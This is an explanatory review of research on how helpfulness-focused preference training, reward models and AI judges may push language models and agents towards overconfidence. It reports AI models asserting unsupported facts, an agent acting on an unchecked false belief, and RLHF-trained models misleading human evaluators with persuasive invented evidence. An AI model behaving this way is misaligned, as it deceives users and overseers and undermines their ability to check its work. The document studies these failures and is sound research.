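# How preference data centred on helpfulness can make AI agents act overconfidently

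## Preference training and the claim about overconfident agents

Preference training is a stage in building AI assistants. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, a human or an AI judge marks the better one in each pair, and the model is then trained to produce responses more like the preferred ones. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Critics argue that judges favour responses that look complete and certain, so the trained model learns to assert more than it has grounds for. They say that when such a model works as an agent, with tools that send messages or delete files, it goes ahead when it should stop and ask.

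The claim concerns helpfulness-dominated preference data, in which labels mostly reflect how useful a response looks and give little or no credit for justified doubt, declining, or asking questions. Preference data need not be like that, but the data for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for much later work, is a well-documented example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness in the training data, and to reverse that order for the final evaluation.

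### Where the preference stage sits

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), so it continues text without necessarily answering anything. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes a large base model completing a sentence about the US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida and a deadline in a gambling law.

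Lambert divides the later training into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate sample answers. By his account, preference tuning works largely on style and on tastes that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to check the outcome, such as whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reward-driven training, gives the same order.

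That last stage, which uses no raters, doesn't always remove what the preference stage put in. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks the open 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through its training. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after the preference stage and stayed high through the training with verifiable rewards. Sycophancy is a different fault from overconfidence, so the result shows only that a habit from preference training can last.

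### What a label records

For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, so one ranking could yield up to 36 pairs. Most comparisons had a single labeller, and labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Newer datasets often use automated methods instead of contractors. For Olmo 3, a heuristic produced 125,000 pairs, and another 125,000 came from a pipeline in which GPT-4.1 picked the preferred and rejected responses from a pool of 23 open models.

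In an invented example, a user asks whether a supplier has received the March payment. One response reads "Yes, the payment arrived on 4 March." The other reads "I could not confirm this; shall I check?" The judge, who cannot see the bank account either, prefers the first. The dataset then stores the prompt with the confident answer marked as chosen and the doubtful one as rejected.

The preference label doesn't record whether the payment arrived or why the judge chose one response over the other. The judge may have mistaken doubt for incompetence, or may have had the better objection that an assistant with access to the account should have looked before replying instead of asking permission to look. The label is the same either way, though the first judge is teaching the model to bluff and the second wants it to check. The strength of the judge's preference is often lost too. *The History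 and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes how developers often reduce rankings to a chosen and a rejected response and discard the size of the difference.

### From labels to a trained model

A reward model turns such records into a score for any response. It is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. To fit it, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired contests. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$ in a form equivalent to this:

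$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss:

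$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled pairs, $y_w$ is the winning response in a pair, $y_l$ is the losing one, $\phi$ is the reward model's adjustable weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the pairs. In the payment example, the loss is about 0.69 if the two responses score equally. It falls to about 0.05 if the confident answer leads by three points, and rises to about 3.05 if the doubtful one does.

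The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both leaves it unchanged. No particular score therefore means that an answer is "true" or "safe to send". When both answers to a question are fabricated, one is still preferred, and training still raises its score.

In classic RLHF the reward model then grades fresh output. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses, scores them, and moves the language model in limited steps towards those that scored well. The quantity to maximise is

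$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. In this formula $\mathcal{D}$ supplies only prompts. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only near the kind of text in its training pairs.

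In Ouyang and colleagues' training setup, the model writes one response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. The score doesn't account for what happens once the user relies on the response.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best policy for the objective above implies a reward of its own, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. Putting that into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss on the language model itself:

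$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $s_\theta(x,y)$ is the implied reward without the part that cancels, and $\mathcal{D}$ is again the set of labelled pairs. The fraction is the probability of a response under the model in training divided by its probability under the frozen copy. On the payment pair, DPO makes "Yes, the payment arrived" more likely relative to "I could not confirm this". The push is strongest when $s_\theta$ is much higher for the rejected response than for the preferred one.

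DPO learns from existing preference pairs, whereas a reward model can score text that no judge has seen, and developers can reuse one that others have trained. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an off-the-shelf reward model and no new human labels. If the judges who labelled a reward model's training data disliked expressions of doubt, an assistant trained with that model could inherit the bias even if its own developers hired no raters.

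### Doubt in words and in numbers

Hedging is wording that signals doubt about a claim while still making it, as in "the payment probably arrived on 4 March". Abstention is declining to answer or act because knowledge or evidence is insufficient. Researchers distinguish the two differently. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines abstention as refusal to answer, then treats it as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty and refusals over potential harm. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test focused on questions that models should not answer directly, uses an AI judge instructed to count "I am not sure" as abstaining, along with replies that point out a problem in the question. One study's abstention rate may therefore include replies that another study would classify as hedging.

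An agent asks a clarifying question to get information missing from the request ("which supplier?"). It seeks permission when it asks the user to authorise a specific action before taking it ("shall I send the payment again?"). An agent over-asks when it does either but could safely have decided or found out for itself. For example, "shall I check?" is arguably over-asking if checking only means opening a ledger.

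Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. In the illustration that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. The usual summary figure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

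$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

$|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ the share of them that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}$ their average confidence.

Suppose an assistant answers five questions. It gives three answers at 90% confidence and gets two right, then gives two at 60% and gets one right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.23 in the 90% bin and 0.10 in the 60% bin, so the ECE is 3/5 × 0.23 + 2/5 × 0.10, or about 0.18. If it had claimed 90% on all five, with the same three correct, the ECE would be 0.30. If it had claimed 60% on all five, the ECE would be zero, but the stated confidence would no longer help tell right answers from wrong ones.

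A model with a low ECE can also mislead readers through its wording. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a philosophical essay on RLHF, describes a hypothetical model that reports 70% confidence on 50 trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right, but phrases every reply as a flat assertion, so a reader who never sees the 70% has no warning that some answers are likely to be wrong.

### Why a wrong action is worse than a wrong answer

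An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools that read or change things. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes how an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs to check in with a person. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations, reasoning and actions on one task.

A wrong answer changes nothing until somebody relies on it. A user who is wrongly told that a payment arrived can still check the account. An agent that makes the same mistake may mark the invoice as settled and email the supplier, and the user may never see the false statement behind those actions. The agent also reads the invoice's settled status at its next step. This is an unflagged error, a mistake passed on with no sign of doubt, so nothing prompts the user, or the agent at a later step, to check it.

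Most actions are less drastic than that. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API. It found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls. Because the sample counts single calls, it cannot show how many whole tasks include an irreversible step. At a rate of 0.8% per call, an agent that makes hundreds of calls is more likely to take such a step than one that makes five.

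### The claim as a chain

The claim about overconfident agents is several claims in a row, and any of them could fail while the others hold:

1. Judges mark down expressed doubt, including doubt that the evidence justifies.
2. Reward models learn this and apply it to responses no judge has seen.
3. Models trained on those scores, or directly on the pairs, express less doubt than before.
4. Agents built on such models ask less and act more.
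5. Retrieved documents and long tasks magnify the damage.

Judges, reward models, assistants and agents each need a separate experiment. Researchers can show judges the same answer with and without a hedge. For reward models, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) attached random high or low confidence scores to identical responses. The reward models clearly preferred the high-confidence copy, whether the response had originally been preferred or rejected. This tests the reward models without involving a trained assistant. Testing the assistant requires comparing it before and after preference training, and testing an agent requires the same comparison with tools attached.

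DeVilling describes the first half of the chain, in which raters pick responses that are helpful, comprehensive and polished, and penalise "I don't know". The reward reflects these preferences, so the model learns to sound informed even when it lacks the information. In one of the essay's examples, an assistant with no access to shipping data promises that a package will arrive within three to five business days. DeVilling calls the underlying fault "structural indifference", meaning that the reward tracks satisfaction and truth has no independent effect on it.

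DeVilling describes the essay as a conceptual paper with illustrative examples and no new benchmarks, and its premise about raters needs separate evidence. The word "structural" is also too strong. If labels reward doubt, the same training should produce more of it, and Ouyang and colleagues saw signs of this in InstructGPT. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. The researchers suspected that this was partly due to their instruction to reward "epistemic humility". InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as its predecessor GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer had to come from supplied text. Whether preference training encourages overconfidence therefore depends on what raters reward, and other parts of training, such as scoring on accuracy alone, could also encourage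 it.

The package example also ends with an answer rather than an action. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gives a reason not to infer a model's actions from its words. Models in that study stated their confidence and chose whether to answer or abstain, with a penalty for wrong answers. They kept answering as the penalty rose, and their average scores fell below zero, especially on the hardest question sets. Instructing them to use their stated confidence when choosing changed almost nothing. The study used quiz questions rather than tool calls, but it shows that a model can report its doubt fairly accurately and still go ahead. Training that corrected only what an agent says about its confidence might therefore leave its actions unchanged.

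## How human and AI judges treat expressed doubt

In text-only preference data, judges tend to mark down answers that express doubt, but the effect on the labels is small, and one dataset about images shows the reverse. The penalty is often larger when researchers give AI judges the same answer with and without a hedge. Human judges in one such test ignored the hedge, but they had been given the correct answer.

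### Hedges in chosen and rejected answers

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) searched four preference datasets for hedges, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and emphatic phrases, such as "without a doubt". The datasets were OpenAI's comparisons of web-researched answers, its comparisons of summaries, Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data, and a synthetic collection of instruction pairs. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. For emphatic phrases, the figures were 2.72% and 2.95%, so judges showed no preference for emphasis, although the researchers had expected one.

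These gaps are tiny. Each pair has one chosen and one rejected text, so the figures imply that judges chose texts with a hedge about 47% of the time and texts with an emphatic phrase about 48%. The gap was a little larger when judges compared the two kinds directly, with hedged texts winning 8% less often than emphatic ones. Both kinds lost to plain text by about 9%.

The count also doesn't control for answer quality. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge is more likely to hedge and more likely to be wrong, so a judge who chose only on quality would still reject more hedged texts. Zhou and colleagues' own tests make this plausible. When they gave nine public models multiple-choice questions, emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%. The gap of half a percentage point in the labels could therefore exist without any bias against doubt.

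Later data show the same pattern. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare replies from two models and vote for the better one. An AI annotator marked which reply in each pair showed more of a given trait. Each trait received a score from −1 to 1, calculated by taking the agreement between the votes and the marks beyond chance and multiplying it by the share of pairs in which the replies differed in that trait. Making more confident statements scored +0.10, while acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05, as did refusing to answer. Ending with a follow-up question scored −0.03, though such a question may only be an offer of more help.

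Because the score multiplies two quantities, −0.05 could reflect a slight dislike of admitted uncertainty that applies to almost all pairs or a stronger dislike that applies to few. If the replies differed in admitted uncertainty in every pair, voters would have favoured the less doubtful reply 52.5% of the time. If they differed in only a fifth of the pairs, voters would have favoured it in 62.5% of those. The scores are also correlations. Being more factually correct scored +0.11, so some of the apparent preference for confidence may be a preference for correctness.

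Movva et al., in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found that users of the same site, later renamed LMArena, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. This finding is only loosely relevant to abstention, because refusing to write something toxic is different from admitting ignorance.

### Plain statements already sound certain

Judges' indifference to emphasis is less reassuring because readers rely on plain statements almost as much as emphatic ones. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants difficult questions about capital cities with only the first words of an imaginary AI agent's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on emphatic openings 89% of the time, plain ones 86% and hedged ones 9.5%. They were divided on phrases in between, such as "I believe it's", which they relied on 64% of the time.

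A model can therefore sound surer just by dropping its hedges, and labels that favour plain text would teach it to do that.

In the follow-up games, new groups of 25 saw Marvin's full answers over 50 rounds and got feedback after each decision. When Marvin was emphatic only about right answers and hedged only wrong ones, participants made the correct decision 97% of the time. When Marvin gave five emphatic wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, accuracy averaged 76% in the rounds with misleading wording and recovered only to 86% once the wording was reliable again. When Marvin instead hedged five right answers, accuracy was lower at first, at 66%, but then recovered to 98%. Overconfidence therefore did more lasting harm than excessive hedging, at least among US participants in a trivia game, after the researchers had removed the lowest-scoring fifth.

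Zhou and colleagues also tested an existing open reward model trained on the four datasets. They had it score responses to a question about a capital city, but each response was only an opening, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings corresponds to odds of more than 350 to 1 in favour of the plain one, a far stronger preference than any in the labels. But because none of these responses contained an answer, they were unlike the complete texts the model had learned to score, and the gap may not carry over to a hedge inside a full reply.

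The last part of the study compared models before and after preference training. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning produced more hedges than emphatic phrases, and the RLHF version did the opposite. LLaMA-2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat models, but the chat models had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training. When asked ordinary questions with no request to state their certainty, the public models included either kind of phrase in only about 5% of answers.

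Zhou and colleagues trace this overconfidence to raters' bias against uncertainty. Their evidence is consistent with that explanation, but the paper includes no experiment that trains a language model on the four datasets and tests whether it stops hedging, so the link between the raters' labels and the models' overconfidence is still an inference.

### What raters notice when checking is hard

Readers notice tone immediately but need time to check facts. To test how much this matters, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some texts, they instructed the models to write authoritatively and persuasively, and for others, cautiously and uncertainly. Crowdworkers judged the texts without seeing these instructions. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5 and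 another marked errors. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 texts themselves.

| Hidden instruction | Texts with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the texts by error rate in the reverse of the researchers' order. The researchers found errors most often in the assertive texts, where the crowdworkers found the fewest, about one for every eleven that the researchers found. The crowdworkers' instructions told them to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence for each pair of texts, which was too little to pay for much checking.

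Quality scores rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), but Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether raters liked assertive texts or perceived good texts as assertive. In a separate set of 900 texts, they estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most and factual errors lowered it much less, so a model trained on such scores would be rewarded more for inventing an answer than for declining.

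The hidden instruction to be cautious also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The error rates above exclude refusals, but the remaining cautious texts also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. A cleaner design changes only the words that express certainty, as *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) does with explanations of a model's reasoning. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased. They also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of perceived quality, but they call this preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

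Answers are harder for raters to judge when the model has learned from feedback like theirs. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long passages by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. One version used a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and another used a reward model trained on human evaluations of this kind of argument. They then gave 35 experienced readers the passage and three minutes per answer to decide whether the model was right.

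After RLHF, readers approved more answers, but the model was hardly more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, readers' acceptance of its answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the Chatbot Arena reward and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the other reward. Programming students with ten minutes per program also accepted more faulty code, 47.9% after training compared with 29.6% before. No suitable set of human ratings existed for the code, so training rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, as an imitation of how students check code.

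The readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, so laziness doesn't explain the change. The arguments had improved. Before training, the model sometimes invented nonsensical evidence, and its arguments could start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, they were more consistent. In one answer about open-access publishing, the model invented economic statistics, and the reader cited them as a reason for agreeing.

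When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled readers far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The study doesn't measure hedging, because the task required a definite choice, but it does show that raters short of time can reward persuasive detail instead of correctness, even with the source text in front of them.

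### When the rater doesn't know either

Labelling schemes also leave little room for the rater's own doubt. Wen and colleagues let readers state their confidence as a percentage but designed the bonuses to discourage an answer of 50%. Standard preference labelling is stricter because the rater has to pick a winner. Some schemes, including Chatbot Arena, allow a tie, but a tie means the answers seem equally good or equally bad, so a rater who can't tell which is better has no way to record that.

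Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research to argue that many such labels may not be preferences at all. In a 1964 study of political opinion, people who answered the same question months apart gave nearly random answers on several issues, which suggests that many had no stable opinion. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically. Other people form a preference only when asked, based on whatever stands out at that moment.

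In the payment example, the most noticeable difference between the replies is that only one gives a definite answer, so a judge with no view on which is true may still pick the confident one.

The ambiguity of the word "helpful" adds to the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. An honest "I could not confirm this" can be informative while giving the user nothing to act on, so two raters could judge it differently even if they value honesty equally.

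To show that unstable labels matter, Ghafouri and colleagues measured raters' inconsistency in two existing datasets. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Opinions about harm are often unsettled, however, and the researchers accept that raters probably do have real preferences when one response is clearly better.

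If unsure raters guessed at random, hedged and plain replies would win equally often, so the labels would be noisier but not biased against doubt. The claim about overconfidence therefore holds only if unsure raters favour the reply that sounds more confident. Hosking and colleagues' results make that likely for crowdworkers, but their experiment didn't require a choice between hedged and unhedged versions of the same answer.

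### AI judges and the same answer with a hedge

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that kind of controlled test on AI judges, which now supply many preference labels. GPT-4o added hedges or emphatic phrases to 2,000 answers to factual questions, and people checked that the edited answers read naturally. Five AI judges, given a reference answer for comparison, then marked each version right or wrong. The claim in each answer stayed the same, so a fair judge should have given every version of it the same mark.

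Most AI judges accepted fewer correct answers when the answers were hedged. When GPT-4 had written the answers, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the plain versions and 73.7% of the hedged ones. For Llama-3-8B, a small open model, the rates were 95.0% and 47.8%. Emphatic phrases also lowered acceptance, though much less, so plain answers did better than hedged or emphatic ones, as they had in Zhou and colleagues' data. GPT-4-turbo was an exception, accepting slightly more hedged answers (88.5%) than plain ones (86.5%).

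The researchers also showed the judges a right and a wrong answer together, which is closer to how preference labelling works. All five judges, including GPT-4-turbo, picked the right answer less often when it alone had a hedge. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% with two plain answers to 88.3%, a smaller drop than on single answers. Llama-3-70B had lost only three points when it judged GPT-4's correct answers singly, but here its accuracy fell from 88.5% to 72.0%. It reacted even more strongly when it compared ordinary responses from two models, where both, one or neither might be right. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's plain responses to those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses.

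Nine human judges, who also had the reference answers, marked a sample of the factual answers. They were right on 87.3% of plain versions and 87.0% of hedged ones. This is consistent with Hosking and colleagues' findings, because their crowdworkers had no reference answers and had to look facts up. People seem to rely on tone mainly when they have no easy way to check an answer. The AI judges marked hedged answers down even though they had the reference answers.

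Part of that penalty may be defensible. Some of the added hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", were so strong that a judge could reasonably read them as declining to answer, even though an answer followed. The *AbstentionBench* judge reads "I am not sure" that way. Clearer instructions might help. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), which covers the evaluation of language-model applications, lists a preference for confident tone among the known biases of AI judges. As a partial correction, it recommends scoring criteria that explicitly credit appropriate hedging. Some of the prompts tried in the 2024 experiments also reduced the bias without removing it.

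### Where judges prefer the hedged answer

VLFeedback, a large dataset of questions about images, shows the opposite preference. Its ratings come from GPT-4V, an AI judge that can process images. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) counted hedges in pairs of responses whose lengths were within 15% of each other. The preferred responses contained 2,664 hedges and the rejected ones 1,794, a ratio of 1.48.

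The ratio of 1.48 makes the effect look larger than it is, mostly because some preferred responses hedge several times. At least one hedge appeared in 60.6% of preferred responses and 55.5% of rejected ones. The judge therefore chose a response with a hedge about 52% of the time, by the same arithmetic used for Zhou and colleagues' figures, compared with 47% in the older text datasets.

The preference carried over into a trained model. Liang and colleagues used DPO to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on VLFeedback pairs labelled using AI judges' ratings. After training, it produced 2.3 times as many hedges across three test sets. These are raw totals, so longer answers could explain some of the rise, but the result still counts against any claim that preference training always removes doubt.

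They also tested three recent judges, Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, on 96 answers about images. Fixed rules changed statements such as "there is X" to "there appears to be X". All three judges scored the edited answers higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on average, and flagged slightly fewer of them as describing things not in the image. But the rules also added a stock opening and a sentence of filler. AI judges often favour longer answers, so the experiment can't show that the hedges caused the higher scores.

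Liang and colleagues built an alternative labelling method that scores how far the image supports a response. In pairs labelled this way, preferred and rejected responses contained almost equal numbers of hedges (a ratio of 1.02), so GPT-4V's preference for hedges seems to have had little to do with whether the image supported the answer. A model trained on GPT-4V's ratings could learn to add "appears to be" to true and false descriptions alike, which would not help a reader tell them apart.

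The two counts also cover different kinds of hedge. Those in VLFeedback include "suggests", "indicating" and "likely", which often introduce an inference, as in "the wet pavement suggests that it has rained". Such phrases add information to a description, whereas "I'm not sure" mostly weakens an answer. The task may matter as well, because a short factual question has one right answer and a hedge makes the reply look weaker. In an open description of an image, the main danger is claiming too much, so the same caution can look like care. This explanation is likely but untested, since neither study varied the type of hedge or the task while holding the judge fixed. If it is right, an agent's report on whether a payment arrived belongs with the short factual questions, where expressing doubt tends to lower the score.

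## How reward models turn a slight dislike of doubt into a strong pressure

In the older text datasets, judges chose the answer with a hedge about 47% of the time, which is only a slight preference against hedging. Yet when two versions of an answer differ only in how sure they sound, some reward models give the surer one a higher score more than 90% of the time.

A reward model can turn a slight dislike of doubt into a strong pressure even when it learns the labels accurately. Judges vary from one comparison to the next, but a reward model gives each text a fixed score. If judges pick the version of an answer without hedges 55% of the time, a reward model that learns this perfectly scores that version about 0.2 points higher, so it ranks that version first every time. A reward model that almost always ranks unhedged answers first therefore has a consistent penalty for doubt, but the penalty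 may be small. Its size matters at the next stage, when training can multiply it.

### Random confidence scores on identical answers

The experiment in which Leng and colleagues added random confidence scores to responses had four conditions. They used almost 3,000 prompts from RewardBench, a test set that pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. A high score was a random whole number from 7 to 10, and a low score was one from 0 to 3. In the main version, the prompt also asked for a rating, from 0 to 10, of how accurate or helpful the response was. The researchers later repeated the tests without that request. These are the results for ArmoRM, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters:

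| Condition | Responses compared | With the request for a rating | Without the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Preferred and rejected, no scores | Picked the rejected one in 8% of pairs | (same test) |
| Confidence reversed | Preferred with a low score, rejected with a high score | Picked the rejected one in 59% | 11% |
| Chosen with confidence | Two copies of the preferred response | Picked the high score in 97% | 61% |
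| Rejected with confidence | Two copies of the rejected response | Picked the high score in 87% | 53% |

A single made-up number overturned most of ArmoRM's correct choices when the prompt included a request for a rating, but had little effect on its choices otherwise.

All 15 models in the study showed the same pattern, favouring high scores on both preferred and rejected responses when the prompt asked for a rating. When the prompt didn't ask for one, 13 still did, usually by smaller margins, and one favoured low scores on both.

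Some of this preference is reasonable. If a prompt asks for a rating of accuracy or helpfulness and the response gives itself two out of ten, a careful human might mark it down too. But a rejected response isn't necessarily wrong. One of those in the experiment adequately explains how to detail a car, and "Confidence: 2" is too low a score for it. The reversed condition is better evidence of a fault, because the random scores changed rankings that the model otherwise got right.

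### Stated confidence before and after training

Leng and colleagues first tested whether assistants pick up the bias by comparing released models from before and after preference training. They asked each model to rate its confidence after every answer. Two models with only supervised fine-tuning gave fairly varied ratings. Their counterparts, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO, gave ratings mostly near the top of the scale.

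This comparison can't show why the ratings rose. A model that has become more accurate should also be more confident, and released models can differ in training data and settings as well as reward. The researchers therefore trained their own models, starting from fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and changed how the reward treated stated confidence.

Their first method, PPO-M, changes the reward model. They took existing preference pairs and made a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each response. They then trained the reward model further with this loss:

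$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CRM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w^{+}) - r_\phi(x,y_w^{-})\big) + \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_l^{-}) - r_\phi(x,y_l^{+})\big)\big]$$

As before, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. A plus marks the copy with a high confidence score, and a minus marks the copy with a low one. The first term rewards high confidence on preferred responses, and the second rewards low confidence on rejected ones.

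The other method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It removes the confidence statement from a response, scores what remains, and then computes the reward as

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta)\,(s - 0.5)$$

where $\hat r$ is the score without the confidence statement, $\Delta$ is a running average of recent scores, $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ is a weight, which the researchers set to 2. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 2 earns a reward of 3 if the model claims full confidence and 1 if it claims none. For an answer that scores 0, full confidence earns −1 and no confidence earns +1. The model gains by sounding sure only when its answer is better than usual, in the reward model's opinion.

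Unlike training with rewards based on correctness, neither method checks whether an answer is true. If the reward model scores a fluent but false answer highly, both methods train the assistant to state it confidently.

Leng and colleagues tested every version on six datasets, once with direct answers and once with step-by-step reasoning. With two base models, that makes 24 results for each method. The table gives simple averages of their figures. AUC is the chance that a model's stated confidence is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

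| Training | Average ECE | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.378 | 0.560 |
| PPO with ordinary prompts | 0.362 | 0.555 |
| PPO with some prompts requesting a confidence score | 0.388 | 0.533 |
| PPO-M | 0.307 | 0.562 |
| PPO-C | 0.298 | 0.563 |

Ordinary PPO had mixed effects on calibration, although the paper describes it as making calibration worse. ECE rose in only 11 of the 24 comparisons with the fine-tuned model, and average ECE fell slightly. This is partly because accuracy improved. On grade-school maths with reasoning, Llama's accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy for a model that is nearly always confident.

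The harm is clearer when some training prompts ask for a confidence score, because the reward can then depend on that score. In that version, ECE rose in 15 of the 24 comparisons. In the extreme case, Llama answered maths questions directly, got 10.5% right and had an ECE of 0.895. Accuracy and ECE add up to 1 here, as they would if the model had reported full confidence in every answer.

PPO-M and PPO-C both lowered the average ECE by about a fifth or more relative to that version, with similar accuracy. But their average AUC is about the same as the fine-tuned model's, so they mostly lowered stated confidence and did little to help the model distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Llama trained with PPO-M still had an ECE of 0.84 on the direct maths questions.

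### Why changing only the reward is causal evidence

PPO-M differs from PPO with the same prompts only in its reward model. Both start from the same fine-tuned model, use the same training algorithm and settings, and train on the same 20,480 prompts, with a request for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn ones. ECE was lower with the modified reward model in all 24 comparisons, so the reward must have caused the difference.

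The extra training changed how Llama's reward model treated confidence much more than it changed the model's general accuracy. Given two copies of a rejected response, the model picked the high-confidence copy in 94% of pairs before the extra training and 38% after it. On RewardBench, it picked the rejected response in 17% of pairs before and 18% after. It therefore seems unlikely that the training helped in some other way, such as by making the model a better judge in general. PPO-C provides further evidence, because it uses the original reward model and changes only the arithmetic, yet it also beat PPO with the same prompts in all 24 comparisons.

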